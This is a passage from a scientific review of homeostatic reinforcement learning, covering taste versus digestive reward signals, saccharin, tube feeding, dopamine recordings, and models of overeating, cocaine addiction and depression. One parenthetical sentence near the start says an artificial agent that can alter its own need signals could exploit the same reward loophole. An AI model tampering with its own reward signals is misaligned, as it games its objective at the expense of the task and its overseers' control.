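If the estimate is wrong, the proof that seeking reward keeps the body stable no longer works. The proof relies on each step starting from the drive at which the last one ended, but now one step ends with D(H + K̂) and the next starts with D(H + K). Suppose a rat is 10 units short of energy, and calorie-free saccharin tastes like 2 units of energy. With n = 4 and m = 3, each drink gives a reward of 5.5 and leaves the deficit at 10, so the next drink gives 5.5 too. At γ = 0.9 an endless supply is worth 55. Real food can never earn more than the starting drive of 21.5, so the best policy is to starve beside the saccharin bottle.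 (An artificial agent that can alter the signals of its own needs could exploit the same loophole.)

Keramati and Gutkin therefore say that their result holds only if K̂ is an unbiased estimate of K, meaning that its errors average to zero. This isn't quite enough, because the drive function is curved. The theorem needs the computed reward to be right on average, which is a stricter condition. For example, a rat might have a deficit of 4 units and eat a meal that supplies exactly 4. If it estimates 2 units from the taste half the time and 6 units the other half, its estimate is right on average. But with either estimate, the rat predicts a remaining deviation of 2 units, so it computes a reward of 3.8 every time, when the real drive reduction is 6.3.

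### Food and water by tube

Food delivered through a tube into the stomach can act on the body without being tasted. In 1952 Neal Miller and Marion Kessen compared milk that hungry rats drank with milk that went into their stomachs through a fistula, a surgical opening. The rats learned to choose the side of a maze that led to milk in the stomach, but they learned faster when they could drink it. Keramati and Gutkin cite the experiment for the stronger claim that food sent straight to the stomach is sometimes not rewarding at all.

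In a 1969 experiment, David McFarland trained two groups of thirsty birds to peck a green key for water, which they drank. He then stopped the green key from delivering water and added a yellow one. Pecking the yellow key brought water to the mouth in one group and sent the same amount into the stomach through a fistula in the other. Both groups gradually abandoned the green key. The birds that could drink pecked the yellow key increasingly often, then less as their thirst eased, while those given water through the fistula never took up pecking it.

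In Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 simulation of this experiment, the agent learns how much water to expect from each key and uses that amount and its current thirst to calculate the drive reduction. Pecking rises while the agent learns about the yellow key, then falls as its internal state nears the set point. The combined model has an advantage here because ordinary reinforcement learning explains only the rise and classical models of regulation explain only the fall. The fistula result is less impressive because Keramati and Gutkin set the sensory estimate to zero for water that bypasses the mouth, so the agent expects nothing from the key and has no reason to peck it.

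McFarland also varied how much of the water went to the mouth and how much directly to the stomach, and the birds stopped responding after the same total amount each time. The model reproduces this because the water's estimated effect determines how attractive a peck is, while its actual effect determines when the deficit is gone. At a deficit of 10, a peck that brings one unit by mouth is worth 2.8. If half the unit goes directly to the stomach, the agent senses only the other half and values the peck at 1.4. Both pecks reduce the deficit by one unit, so the two agents stop at the same total, but the one that tastes less responds more slowly. Keramati and Gutkin predict that real animals will also reach satiety sooner if more of their water comes by mouth.

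### Sham drinking and the brain's estimate of its own state

In sham feeding, the reverse of tube feeding, the animal tastes and swallows food, but the food drains out through an opening before the body can absorb it. Rats in this condition eat far more than in a normal meal. This fits the 2014 model, in which satiation depends only on food's effects after the animal swallows it, not on its taste.

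Experiments with water contradict that part of the model. In *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026) recorded from thirst-promoting neurons during sham drinking. The neurons quickly fell quiet and the animals became less thirsty, although they had absorbed no water. The effect grew with the amount they drank and lasted for tens of minutes after they stopped. Water had to pass through the mouth, since licking or swallowing alone did not produce the effect. An earlier study in mice, *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, found that neurons of this kind combined signals from the mouth with information about the composition of the blood, in effect predicting the body's future water balance.

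Signals from the mouth therefore seem to change the brain's estimate of the internal state as well as the reward. This would solve the rat's problem of when to stop drinking, because each mouthful would lower the estimated deficit as soon as the rat drank it. The 2014 simulations avoid the problem artificially by letting water change the internal state immediately.

Adding this to the model would also undo much of the harm from a wrong estimate. If reward is the fall in the *estimated* drive, saccharin that tastes like 2 units of energy still gives a reward of 5.5 at first. But when no energy arrives, the estimated deficit returns to 10, and the rat receives a punishment of 5.5. The drives again cancel in pairs, so the total reward can never exceed the starting drive. The rat now minimizes its estimated deviation from the set point, which misleads it only while the estimate is wrong. Saccharin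 keeps some of its appeal because the punishment comes later and is discounted. If the correction takes ten steps and γ = 0.9, one drink is worth 5.5 − 1.9 = 3.6. Slower digestion would leave saccharin with more of its false value.

The estimate can also improve with experience. When Liu and colleagues repeated the sham drinking, it suppressed thirst less and less. They infer that the relief from a drink is a learned prediction of the body's future state, since a fixed reflex to water in the mouth should have kept working. Further experiments with strong salt solution showed that the learning can go in either direction.

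### Saccharin

The saccharin objection to Hull came from experiments by Sheffield, Roby and Campbell, as *Responsiveness and Reliability of a Sipping Device to Measure Motivation* recounts. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the sweet taste makes the animal overestimate how much saccharin will reduce the drive.

If saccharin's taste deceives rats into expecting energy, the model can explain why a hungry rat works for it. At the set point, however, the model treats even real energy as punishing, so a deceived rat should avoid saccharin. The sipping-device paper describes a study in which deprived and non-deprived rats pressed a bar for saccharin at similar rates. The non-deprived rats may have been slightly hungry, but the model would then predict much less pressing from them than from the deprived ones. Either sweetness has some value that does not depend on energy deficits, or the rats were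 working to satisfy a need that the model leaves out. Keramati and Gutkin add a separate reward for palatability when they model overeating.

A misleading taste should also lose its appeal with experience if the animal can correct its estimate. Beeler, McCutcheon, Cao and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food* by separating taste from nutrition in several tasks. Taste alone created a preference and increased consumption. But it reinforced behaviour much less without nutrition, and responding did not grow over time as it did for sucrose. Earlier exposure to saccharin also greatly reduced the dopamine released in response to its taste, while earlier exposure to sucrose had no such effect. Beeler and colleagues conclude that taste works like a conditioned stimulus, a cue whose effect depends on the nutrition that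 usually follows it.

### Nutrition without taste

If taste is only a cue, an animal that lacks it should still be able to learn to prefer nutritious food by using another cue. Ivan de Araujo and colleagues tested this in 2008 with mice that could not taste sweetness because they lacked the gene Trpm5. According to Scientific American, normal mice strongly preferred sucrose solution to water at the start, but the sweet-blind mice did not. After six days of alternating access to water and sucrose, both strains drank significantly more sucrose. The sweet-blind mice had therefore learned to prefer sucrose, and must have recognised it by something other than sweetness, such as its texture or the position of the bottle.

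In Keramati and Gutkin's terms, the sensory estimate for this solution started near zero and rose because of the sucrose's effects inside the body. They had allowed for such learning in 2014, but they kept the estimate at zero in their simulations of tube-delivered water and did not specify how the brain would detect the error.

Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, found a dopamine signal that may track rehydration separately from the act of drinking. They deprived mice of water overnight, let them drink for five minutes and recorded from dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain. While the mice licked, 22 per cent of the neurons became active. About ten minutes after drinking began, when the bottle was gone, 39 per cent became active in a second wave. When the mice drank a salt solution that dehydrated them,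 the neurons were active during licking but their activity did not increase later.

Water delivered directly to the stomach also produced the second wave, and the activity lasted about half an hour. The wave was smaller if the mice had not been thirsty, as drive reduction would predict. Grove and colleagues also injected water or concentrated salt solution into the abdomen. Many dopamine neurons became more active as the water diluted the blood and less active as the salt concentrated it. Largely separate groups of neurons responded to nutrients.

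Grove and colleagues tested whether mice learn from this late signal by giving them two flavoured drinks. Each lick of one flavour triggered an infusion of an equal volume of water into the stomach, and each lick of the other triggered an infusion of an equal volume of saline. At first, the mice could not tell from taste which drink would rehydrate them. After three one-hour training sessions, they strongly preferred the flavour that had been paired with water, even when tested without infusions.

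The mice could have learned the preference from dopamine released while they drank, so Grove and colleagues shortened access to ten minutes and used light to silence the dopamine neurons only from minute 10 to minute 60. Mice with silenced neurons did not learn the preference, while control mice did. This is good causal evidence that dopamine activity well after a drink gives value to its flavour. The task made it easy to link that activity to the right flavour, because the mice met each flavour in a separate session. Outside the laboratory, an animal may sample several foods in a few minutes. Dayan cites experiments in which animals given nutritious and non-nutritious pellets less than two minutes apart were poor at telling which had nourished them.

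The late wave is also somewhat hard to explain if dopamine carries only reward prediction errors. A mouse that has drunk water all its life should have learned that rehydration follows drinking, so its dopamine neurons should not respond when the water reaches its blood. The timing may vary too much for the mouse to predict. Alternatively, these neurons may signal hydration itself, which would explain why their activity follows the concentration of the blood so closely.

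### Liking as a first draft

One interpretation of these findings is that taste gives an early estimate of a food's value, which later signals from the body correct. Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, models this idea with potential-based shaping. "Liking" is Berridge's term for the immediate pleasure of a taste, which researchers judge in animals from movements of the face and mouth. In Dayan's model, a sweet taste raises the potential, producing an immediate reward, and the potential falls again when digestion reveals the food's actual value. The two changes cancel, so taste can speed up learning without altering the value the animal finally learns.

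In Dayan's first simulation, an agent has a 30 per cent chance of finding a morsel of food, and digestion delivers a reward of 1 ten steps after the morsel appears. Ordinary temporal-difference learning passes that value back one step at a time, which takes many trials because the agent usually finds nothing. If the taste raises the potential by 1 until digestion is over, the agent learns much sooner that its starting point is worth 0.3.

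This works best if the early signal lasts as long as digestion. When Dayan made it fade steadily instead, the agent learned quickly, partly unlearned the value between about trials 200 and 400, then recovered. Each drop in the potential produced a small negative prediction error, and these errors reached the starting point before the positive signal from digestion did. A brain would also have to remember which food had raised the potential, which seems impossible to Dayan over long delays.

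Dayan then simulated three flavours with different combinations of sweetness and nutrition:

| Flavour | Value suggested by taste | Value found by digestion | Course of learning | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not sweet, very nutritious | 0 | 2 | Slow rise | 2 |
| Very sweet, no nutrition | 2 | 0 | Fast rise, then decline | 0 |
| Moderate in both | 1 | 1 | Fast rise | 1 |

Dayan knew of no experiment that had compared all three, but the sweet-blind mice resemble the first row and Beeler and colleagues' saccharin results resemble the second. The sweet flavour's value ends at zero because the simulation does not discount future rewards. With discounting, the two changes in potential cancel only if the bonus includes γ, as in Ng and colleagues' formula. Drive-reduction reward does not include γ, so saccharin kept a value of 3.6 in the earlier example.

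### The signal from digestion as the real reward

Weber, Yee and colleagues (2025), in *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning*, go further and identify reward with signals that arise after food leaves the mouth. These signals, which the animal does not consciously notice, reflect what the body gains in energy, nutrients and water. Tastes and other early signals are "secondary and proxy rewards", which help the animal learn and plan ahead but cannot sustain its behaviour for long. Like Keramati and Gutkin, Weber and colleagues hold that the size of the reward depends on the animal's internal state.

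Dana Small, a co-author of that paper, makes the claim more strongly in *In defense of pleasure* (Sung and Small, 2025), which argues that signals from digestion are necessary and sufficient to sustain food reward, and that delicious flavours are neither. Sung and Small trace these signals to the upper intestine, which detects nutrients, and to the vein that carries blood from the gut to the liver, where the body detects energy use. The vagus nerve and spinal nerves carry the signals to the brain, which releases dopamine. They cite human studies in which such signals made people consume more of a flavour, and changed the brain's response to it, without a corresponding change in how much people liked it.

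The human evidence is mixed. *Metabolic interoceptive rewards shape affect, but not action* tested whether such signals would bias people's decisions toward approaching things. According to its title, the signals affected feelings but not actions, which is almost the opposite of the pattern Sung and Small describe.

In both Dayan's account and this one, the signal from digestion ultimately determines how rewarding a food is. They differ on where taste gets its value. Dayan's shaping function can be inborn, so sweetness could be rewarding the first time an animal tastes it. If flavours are conditioned reinforcers, as Sung and Small hold, a sweet taste should not be rewarding until the animal has learned that energy follows. Newborn babies make faces of apparent pleasure when they taste sugar, which favours an inborn value. But the faces only show liking. A fair test would be whether an animal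 would work for a sweet taste if it had never received calories with one.

### What each account predicts for sweeteners and tube feeding

Sweeteners do little to separate these two accounts, because both predict that a sweetener will be attractive at first and become much less so as the body fails to receive energy. They do count against a version of homeostatic reinforcement learning in which the sensory estimate never changes, since that version predicts that a hungry rat will always find saccharin equally rewarding. If the brain keeps a separate estimate for each flavour, a diet drink should lose its own appeal without affecting that of sugar, whereas with a single estimate for sweetness, the diet drink would make sugar less rewarding too.

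Tube feeding is a better test because it delivers food to the stomach without taste. If taste supplied the whole reward, an animal would never work for food delivered this way. Dayan's model implies that it could learn to, but slowly, because the benefit is delayed and there is no taste to provide an early estimate of it. If signals from digestion are sufficient, as Sung and Small say, the animal should keep working for the food.

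Results from tube feeding weigh against the claim that reducing a deficit is sufficient to reinforce behavior. *Ingestive Classics*, published by the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, describes an early report that rats pressed a bar for liquid food delivered through a tube from the nose to the stomach. The experimenters did not say whether the rats licked or gnawed the bar, and doing so could have given them something to taste or feel during each infusion. In 1976 Trojniar and Cytawa switched rats from food by mouth to food by tube. The rats pressed vigorously in the first session, then less and less over the next nine, as did rats that received only water or nothing. Grove and colleagues note that attempts to train animals with stomach infusions of water as the only reward had also failed.

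*The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* argues from such results that signals from the gut change how rewarding a flavour is, rather than being rewards themselves. It also argues that food put directly into the stomach rarely reinforces an action unless the volume is large, partly because each small portion takes effect too slowly to reward a particular press. Slowness is probably not the whole explanation, because Trojniar and Cytawa also gave some rats morphine through the stomach tube, and those rats kept pressing through all ten sessions. Morphine also takes time to reach the brain from the stomach, so a delayed effect can sustain pressing if it is strong enough. Dayan also cites evidence that mice will work vigorously for sugar because of its effect after swallowing, which the vagus nerve carries to dopamine neurons.

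Together with the flavour experiments, these results suggest that animals associate signals from digestion most easily with something they have just tasted, and only weakly with a lever or a key. Tube feeding would then relieve a patient's hunger without making meals more attractive. If the patient tasted a distinctive flavour during each feed, that flavour should gradually become more appealing.

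## Overeating, addiction and loss of appetite

Some people overeat until they are ill or take drugs that damage their bodies. When *eLife*'s editors first considered Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 paper, they cited obesity and drug-taking as "clearly not physiologically homeostatic" and asked whether they undermined the theory's basic assumptions. Keramati and Gutkin replied that they had already simulated irrational behaviour but thought the subject too large for the paper. They added a section on overeating and left drug addiction for later work.

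Homeostatic reinforcement learning attributes harmful behaviour to a fault in the system that computes reward. The proof that seeking reward keeps the body stable assumes that the brain measures the internal state correctly, compares it with the right set point and adds nothing else to the reward. If any of these assumptions fails, an animal can pursue reward efficiently and still harm itself. The danger is that researchers could explain away any harmful behaviour by proposing a new fault, and one reviewer already doubted that the theory was falsifiable. A proposed fault should therefore predict something besides the symptom it was introduced to explain.

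### A bonus for palatable food

A misleading taste cannot by itself make an animal eat past its set point, where any expected gain in energy counts as a punishment. To produce overeating, Keramati and Gutkin added a constant bonus T to the reward:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

T is positive for very palatable food and zero for ordinary food. They based this on evidence that stimulating opioid receptors in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, makes animals eat more high-fat food, and that drugs that mimic dopamine can cause overeating long after the body has enough energy.

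The effect of T is easiest to see with a squared drive (n = 2 and m = 1). If x is the energy deficit, the reward is

x² − (x − K)² + T = 2Kx − K² + T

Now consider an animal that gets no bonus but has a set point s units higher. Its deficit is x + s, so its reward is

(x + s)² − (x + s − K)² = 2Kx − K² + 2Ks

The two rewards are equal when s = T/(2K), so the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by that amount. Underestimating the internal state by the same amount also has this effect, because the deficit again appears to be x + s.

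With T = 4 and K = 2, the shift is 1. Without the bonus, an agent that looks only one bite ahead eats when its deficit exceeds 1, and each bite leaves it with a surplus of just under 1. With the bonus, it eats as soon as it has any deficit and ends up with a surplus of almost 2. The equivalence also holds for an agent that plans ahead, if its body uses energy at a constant rate c. The agent with the raised set point then receives Tc/K less reward at every step than the agent with the bonus, whatever it does, so both have the same best policy.

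In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, agents started 50 units below the set point. Those given ordinary food settled at the set point, while those given palatable food of equal energy content ate more and settled above it. When both foods were available, agents preferred the palatable one and again settled above the set point.

This simulation assumes overeating more than it explains it, since a reward that does not depend on need will push the agent past its set point. The simulation also produces a fixed surplus, not continuing weight gain. Keramati and Gutkin speculate that a lasting surplus would lead the body to store more energy, but they do not model the storage. Because T is constant, the tenth bite is as pleasant as the first, apart from its effect on the deficit. Anselme (2016) points out that animals and people eat more when they have a variety of flavours than when they have only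 one, which a constant bonus cannot explain.

The formula makes the odd prediction that adding calories to a food without changing its taste should reduce overeating, because the shift gets smaller as the food's energy content rises. Sugar and fat add both pleasure and calories, so they increase the surplus only if T grows faster than K. For saccharin, K is zero and the shift has no limit, so the agent would never stop drinking. Anselme notes that animals drink more saccharin solution than water, but they do stop.

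Switching an animal from palatable food back to ordinary food would show whether it overeats because palatable food carries a bonus or because that food has raised its set point. The animal should return to its old level if the cause is the bonus, but overeat ordinary food too if its set point has risen.

### Cocaine and a rising set point

Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder*, attribute addiction to a shift in the set point. In their model, cocaine quickly raises an internal variable, which then falls as the body clears the drug. If the variable is below its set point, the rise reduces the drive and is rewarding. Each infusion also raises the set point slightly, and abstinence slowly lowers it again. The agent is a model-based learner, so the value it assigns to cocaine depends on its current deficit.

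The main evidence is a 1998 experiment in which Serge Ahmed, a co-author of the model, and George Koob let rats press a lever for cocaine. Rats given one hour of access a day kept their intake low and stable, but those given six hours took increasing amounts over the following days. In the model, the set point recovers during 23 hours without cocaine, but 18 hours are not enough. A higher set point requires more drug because the body clears more cocaine in a given time when the concentration is higher. If it clears a tenth of the drug in a given period, an animal must replace 10 units to stay at 100 and 15 to stay at 150.

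With a single set of parameter values, the model reproduced several other findings in rats:

| Experiment | Behaviour of the rats | Explanation in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Different session lengths | Intake escalates only above a minimum session length, and faster in longer sessions | In short sessions, the set point recovers fully before the next day |
| Larger dose per press | Fewer infusions, but about the same total intake | Each dose keeps the variable near the set point for longer |
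| Cocaine paired with electric shock, then shock removed | All rats take less during the shocks, but only those with a history of long access soon resume | A larger deficit makes them try the lever again and find that the shock has gone |
| Free dose of cocaine after the lever has stopped working | Pressing returns for a while, more strongly after larger doses | The rat has learned that the lever fails when it is drug-free, but not when it is under cocaine |

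The last row concerns relapse. Drive reduction alone would wrongly predict that a free dose makes a rat less interested in the lever, because the dose reduces the deficit. The model avoids this error by treating "under cocaine" and "drug-free" as separate situations, each with its own expectations about the lever. In the experiment, rats that had had long access received free doses of up to 1 mg on each of ten days, while the lever delivered nothing. After the largest doses, pressing took 5 to 10 minutes to peak. In the model, this delay comes from overshoot, since more cocaine is unattractive until the variable has dropped below the set point. The effect of the free doses faded over the ten days, which the model explains by the rats learning that the lever no longer worked even under cocaine.

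### Predictions about cocaine

Keramati and colleagues also tested two predictions. The first was that rats with higher set points would start working for cocaine at smaller doses and reach higher maximum rates of infusion. In published data from 17 rats, the smallest effective dose was inversely correlated with the maximum rate, as predicted. But this is weak evidence that the rats' set points differed. Total intake hardly changes with dose, so any rat that starts at a smaller dose has to take infusions more often. A rat that needs 2 mg an hour has to take 8 infusions at 0.25 mg, or 16 at 0.125 mg. Rats that differed only in how much they minded pressing the lever would show the same correlation.

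The second prediction is more informative, and Keramati and Gutkin had already published a version of it in 2014. In earlier regulatory models of cocaine use, a rat presses as soon as its drug level falls to a threshold, so if each dose suddenly becomes smaller, the rat should move directly to a faster steady rate. In the homeostatic model, the rat lets its level fall below the set point because it expects the next dose to raise it back above that point. If that dose is too small, the rat still has a deficit and should make a quick burst of presses before settling down.

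Keramati and colleagues tested this in 21 rats by cutting the cocaine dose from 1 mg to 0.125 mg after the first hour. As the model predicted, the first two intervals between infusions were significantly shorter than the intervals between the 10th and 20th. However, animals may also press faster when a reward is unexpectedly small, whether or not they have a deficit. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by automatically giving the rat the missing cocaine after its first press. If rats press faster to fill a deficit, the burst of pressing should then disappear.

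The model's biggest weakness is that nobody has identified the regulated variable. Keramati and colleagues first suggest the background level of dopamine in the striatum, then argue that the brain more likely regulates the activity of certain neurons that respond to dopamine. Reduced activity in these neurons could contribute to a raised set point, but the evidence is incomplete. Studies have found fewer dopamine D2 receptors in people addicted to cocaine and in monkeys after long use, but not consistently in rats. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that the only objective measure of the deficit is drug-taking, which brings back some of the circularity that drive reduction was supposed to remove.

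The same problem affects the first use of cocaine. An animal at its set point would find the drug punishing, so the model requires a deficit before the first dose. In the simulations, the drug-free level is 0 and the initial set point is 100. Most laboratory rats learn to take cocaine if the dose is high enough, so most would need this deficit. Keramati and colleagues suggest that bare cages cause it by providing too little stimulation. They cite the Rat Park experiment, in which rats in a large colony with things to do drank much less morphine than rats that lived alone. This fits their suggestion, but rats with better things to do might drink less morphine even if their deficit were unchanged.

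A rival model attributes addiction to a fault in learning. In *Addiction as a computational process gone awry*, Redish (2004) added a drug-induced rise in dopamine that learning cannot cancel. The prediction error therefore never falls to zero, so the drug's learned value keeps rising and the agent chooses it too often. Keramati and colleagues object that an agent relying on stored values would not space its infusions regularly, because it would keep pressing the lever after passing the set point and then stay away long after it needed more. Rats take cocaine at regular intervals even after their intake has escalated, which favours a model in which the agent plans using its current internal state.

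*Rethinking computational models of addiction* argues that models based on reinforcement learning struggle to predict relapse or recovery. The cocaine model makes predictions about both, but they still need testing. Even after free doses stop making a rat press the lever, its set point should still be high, and its intake should return to the escalated level within one six-hour session once the lever delivers cocaine again. Three hours of access a day should keep intake at its current level, whether high or low, because the set point rises during each session as much as it falls afterwards.

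### Appetite and enjoyment in depression

Depression can increase or reduce appetite, and often reduces enjoyment. In *The computational structure of consummatory anhedonia*, Hall et al. (2024) address the loss of enjoyment during an experience, which psychiatrists call consummatory anhedonia. They propose that enjoyment reflects progress toward a person's goals, and use this idea to give a qualitative account of how stress and unhelpful beliefs reduce enjoyment. Yoshida and colleagues interpret the proposal as describing a distortion of the drive function.

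The drive function can produce something similar even when working normally, because an unrelated need lowers the value of an outcome. For the rat that is 10 units short of water, a salt deficit of 20 units would cut the value of the two-unit drink from 5.5 to 0.65. If a distant personal goal acts like the salt deficit, a person could stop enjoying food even though their basic ability to feel pleasure is intact. A follow-up paper, *Goal progress shapes hedonic experience*, argues that there is little evidence that this ability is impaired. This account predicts that enjoyment will recover when people make progress toward the goal or give it up.

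In *Heterogeneous appetite patterns in depression*, Uchida, Hikida and colleagues (2024) simulate appetite but do not study patients. They multiply the deviation from the set point by a factor η, which represents how strongly the brain senses a deficit. A value below 1 makes the deficit seem smaller than it is, and a value above 1 makes it seem larger.

In the first task, a food-deprived agent chose between eating and doing nothing at each of 100 steps, and Uchida and colleagues compared 40 runs per condition. Agents with a low η got less reward from each meal, ate less often and spent more time in deficit than agents with a high η, which corrected their deficit quickly. Uchida and colleagues compare these results with brain scans of depressed patients. Patients with reduced appetite had lower activity in reward areas and in the insula, a region that processes signals from the body, while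 those with increased appetite had higher activity.

The model matches loss of appetite better than increased appetite. A high η does not change the set point, so the agent regulates its energy well instead of overeating. Overeating would require a different fault, such as a palatability bonus or a raised set point.

In the second task, an agent could take a snack at the bottom of a mountain or spend energy climbing to a large meal at the top. Each condition had 30 runs, which ended once the agent had eaten 15 large meals. Agents that discounted the future heavily or chose more randomly spent more time near the snacks. The paper's results section describes agents with a high η as reaching the top more efficiently, but its discussion describes them as having difficulty doing so.

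A deeper problem with η is that both tasks involve only one nutrient, so η multiplies every reward, and therefore every learned value, by the same constant. The agent's choices depend on these values multiplied by another parameter, β, which sets how consistently it picks the best option. Halving all the values therefore has the same effect on choices as halving β. In these tasks, an agent that barely senses its hunger behaves just like one that senses it normally but chooses more randomly. Uchida and colleagues stress that different faults can produce the same symptom, but in this case no record of what the agent ate could distinguish these two faults.

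The size of the reward signal could distinguish a low η from a low β, because only a low η shrinks the reward from a given meal at a given level of hunger. Comparing choices about food and money could also help. Weak sensing of hunger should make a hungry person's choices less consistent for food but not for money, whereas a low β should affect both. *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* found no general impairment in learning from reward among people with anhedonic traits. It also cites a meta-analysis in which people with mood and anxiety disorders had reward learning rates only 0.02 standard deviations below those of other people, though the studies varied considerably. These results make a general learning fault less likely, but they don't rule out a fault that affects only food. To find one, researchers would have to give the same people both kinds of choice,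 once when hungry and once after a meal.

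## Tests against choices and dopamine recordings

Keramati and Gutkin ended their 2014 paper with five predictions. An animal should reach satiety sooner if it takes more of its water by mouth, value an outcome less if it overshoots the set point, and take a helpful outcome before a harmful one. It should also learn arbitrary actions that prevent a disturbance, and respond in a burst when each dose suddenly gets smaller. The last prediction has the most direct support, because rats responded in a burst when their cocaine dose fell from 1 mg to 0.125 mg. Most of the evidence on the other four comes from experiments with other purposes.

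### How the other predictions have fared

A 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues compared the effects of salt in the mouth and in the stomach on drinking in salt-deprived mice. Salt water infused into the stomach before a drinking test did not change how much salt water the mice drank, but a strong salty taste during the test reduced it. Signals from the mouth therefore curbed drinking sooner than signals from the stomach, as Keramati and Gutkin predicted, but not for the reason they gave. In their model, only absorbed water or salt satisfies the animal, and taste brings satiety sooner only by making the animal drink faster.

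Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita (2022), in *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation*, reproduced both results with a homeostatic model of salt appetite. The infused agent started with half its deficit filled but still drank about as much over 100 trials. In the taste condition, the agent tasted salt whatever it did, so doing nothing seemed almost as rewarding as drinking. This explanation implies that a salty taste before the test should have no effect on drinking. If signals from the mouth instead lower the brain's estimate of the deficit, as Liu and colleagues' sham-drinking results suggest, an earlier taste should also reduce drinking.

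The overshoot prediction is hard to test because an animal given too much food can leave the rest. A huge bowl is then no worse than an adequate one, even if reward is drive reduction. The experimenter has to deliver the whole portion, for example by infusing it into the mouth, and see whether the animal learns to avoid the cue for it. Rats with enough sodium avoid strong salt solution, which fits the theory but only shows what happens at the set point. The prediction is about a slightly deprived animal given increasingly large portions.

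Discounting alone would lead an animal to take relief before a disturbance, but the order can reverse when the disturbance is painful. In *Neurobiological Substrates of Dread* (Berns et al., 2006), some people chose a stronger electric shock to avoid waiting for a weaker one. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because waiting for a shock is itself unpleasant and a shock is not a regulated deficit.

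Naqshbandi and Roberts (2006), in *Anticipation of Future Events in Squirrel Monkeys and Rats*, came close to testing the prediction about arbitrary actions. They let animals that were not thirsty choose between a large and a small portion of a food that causes thirst, then removed the water and returned it sooner if the animal had chosen the small portion. The monkeys learned to choose the small portion, which reduced a future deficit, but the rats kept choosing the large one. The rats' failure is a difficulty for a theory based mostly on experiments with rats, though the thirst may have come too long after the choice for them to connect the two.

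### Three explanations of the effect of need

Almost every theory predicts that a hungry animal will work harder for food, so that finding alone does not favour any one of them. At least three hypotheses could explain it. Under *drive difference*, reward is the reduction in drive. Under *multiplication*, reward is the fixed value of each unit of food multiplied by the animal's current need. Under *vigour*, need affects how quickly and persistently an animal acts on what it has learned, but not the learning itself.

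| Possible finding | Drive difference | Multiplication | Vigour |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal later prefers an option it learned about when hungry | Yes, if it stores values | Yes, if need multiplies reward during learning | No |
| An outcome that worsens a deficit becomes punishing | Yes | Only if the multiplier can be negative | No |
| A portion far larger than the deficit loses value | Yes | No | No |
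| Hunger lowers the value of water | Yes, if m > 1 | No | No |

### Salt taste in depleted rats

Salt and water help separate these hypotheses because an experimenter can make the same liquid attractive or repulsive by changing the body's state. *Parallels and Overlap*, a 2018 review, noted this advantage but found that few researchers had used it while recording dopamine in real time.

In 2016, Cone and colleagues infused salt solution into the mouths of five sodium-depleted rats ten times and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. Dopamine rose after each infusion, and it rose more after the first five infusions than after the last five. In rats with enough sodium, salt produced no rise. Fortin and Roitman found in 2018 that lithium chloride, which tastes like table salt to a rat, also raised dopamine in depleted rats, while potassium chloride did not.

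In the same line of research, a cue for salt evoked dopamine only after many pairings with salt while the rats were depleted, and then only when they were depleted again. Need therefore affected what the rats learned as well as how they later responded, which is inconsistent with the vigour hypothesis. In the salt-cue experiment, by contrast, rats approached the lever the first time they were deficient, so something other than this slowly learned dopamine response may have driven them.

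In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, Duriez and colleagues fitted a homeostatic model to these results. They tuned six parameters: the set point, the learning rate, the consistency of choice, the sodium in each drink, the sodium lost per trial and the effort of drinking. They tuned all six to match one number, which many combinations of the parameters can produce. When depleted rats could drink both sodium and potassium solutions, 10 per cent of what they drank was potassium solution. They did not use the dopamine data in the tuning, so those data did at least provide a separate test.

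The model's prediction errors, like the rats' dopamine, were larger for the first five infusions than for the last five. But this decline provides almost no evidence about drive reduction. In the model's drinking test the set point was 212, and in the infusion test the depleted agent started at 2 and gained about 0.38 per infusion. If the set point was similar in both, ten infusions filled less than 2 per cent of the deficit, so salt was nearly as rewarding at the end as at the start. The prediction error fell because the agent learned to expect the salt. An agent with a fixed reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1 would show a similar decline, with errors averaging 0.82 over the first five infusions and 0.48 over the last five.

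Computing reward as a difference in drive also gives nearly the same result as computing it by multiplication when doses are this small. With a squared drive, a dose of 0.38 and a deficit of 210, the two rewards differ by less than 0.1 per cent.

Duriez and colleagues scaled the largest response to 1 in both the rats and the model, so they tested only the relative sizes of the responses. They found no significant difference between model and data, but with five or six rats per condition, even a fairly poor model could pass that test. For rats with enough sodium, the model predicts a negative error, but the recordings showed no change. Duriez and colleagues suggest that the dopamine baseline may have been too low for a dip to appear. This is plausible, but under this explanation either a flat response or a dip would have fitted the model.

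The model also predicts how rats would respond to lithium, which tastes salty but supplies no sodium. If rats can drink both sodium and lithium solutions, they should learn to expect half as much sodium from a salty taste as the sodium solution supplies, because half their salty drinks supply none. If only lithium is available, they should gradually stop drinking it. Testing this would be difficult because lithium makes rats ill, and researchers routinely use it to teach them to avoid a taste. Rats might stop drinking it because of nausea, whatever they had learned about its sodium content.

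### Water and salt in the same mouse

In *Flexible value coding in the mesolimbic dopamine system*, Ozawa, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025) looked for dopamine responses below baseline. They restricted mice's water, then sodium, then water again, and offered them single 10-microlitre drops of water or salt solution. They recorded with fibre photometry, in which an implanted optical fibre picks up light from fluorescent sensors. One group of mice had sensors for the activity of dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, and another for dopamine in the nucleus accumbens.

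In thirsty mice, water raised both signals. Strong salt solution raised them briefly and then pushed them below baseline. In salt-deprived mice the pattern reversed, with a rise for salt and a dip for water. The original pattern returned when the mice were thirsty again, so the order of the phases does not explain the reversal. Simple multiplication could shrink a response to zero but not make it negative. These dips are the best dopamine evidence for drive difference over simple multiplication, although a model with a negative weight for unwanted salt could also produce them.

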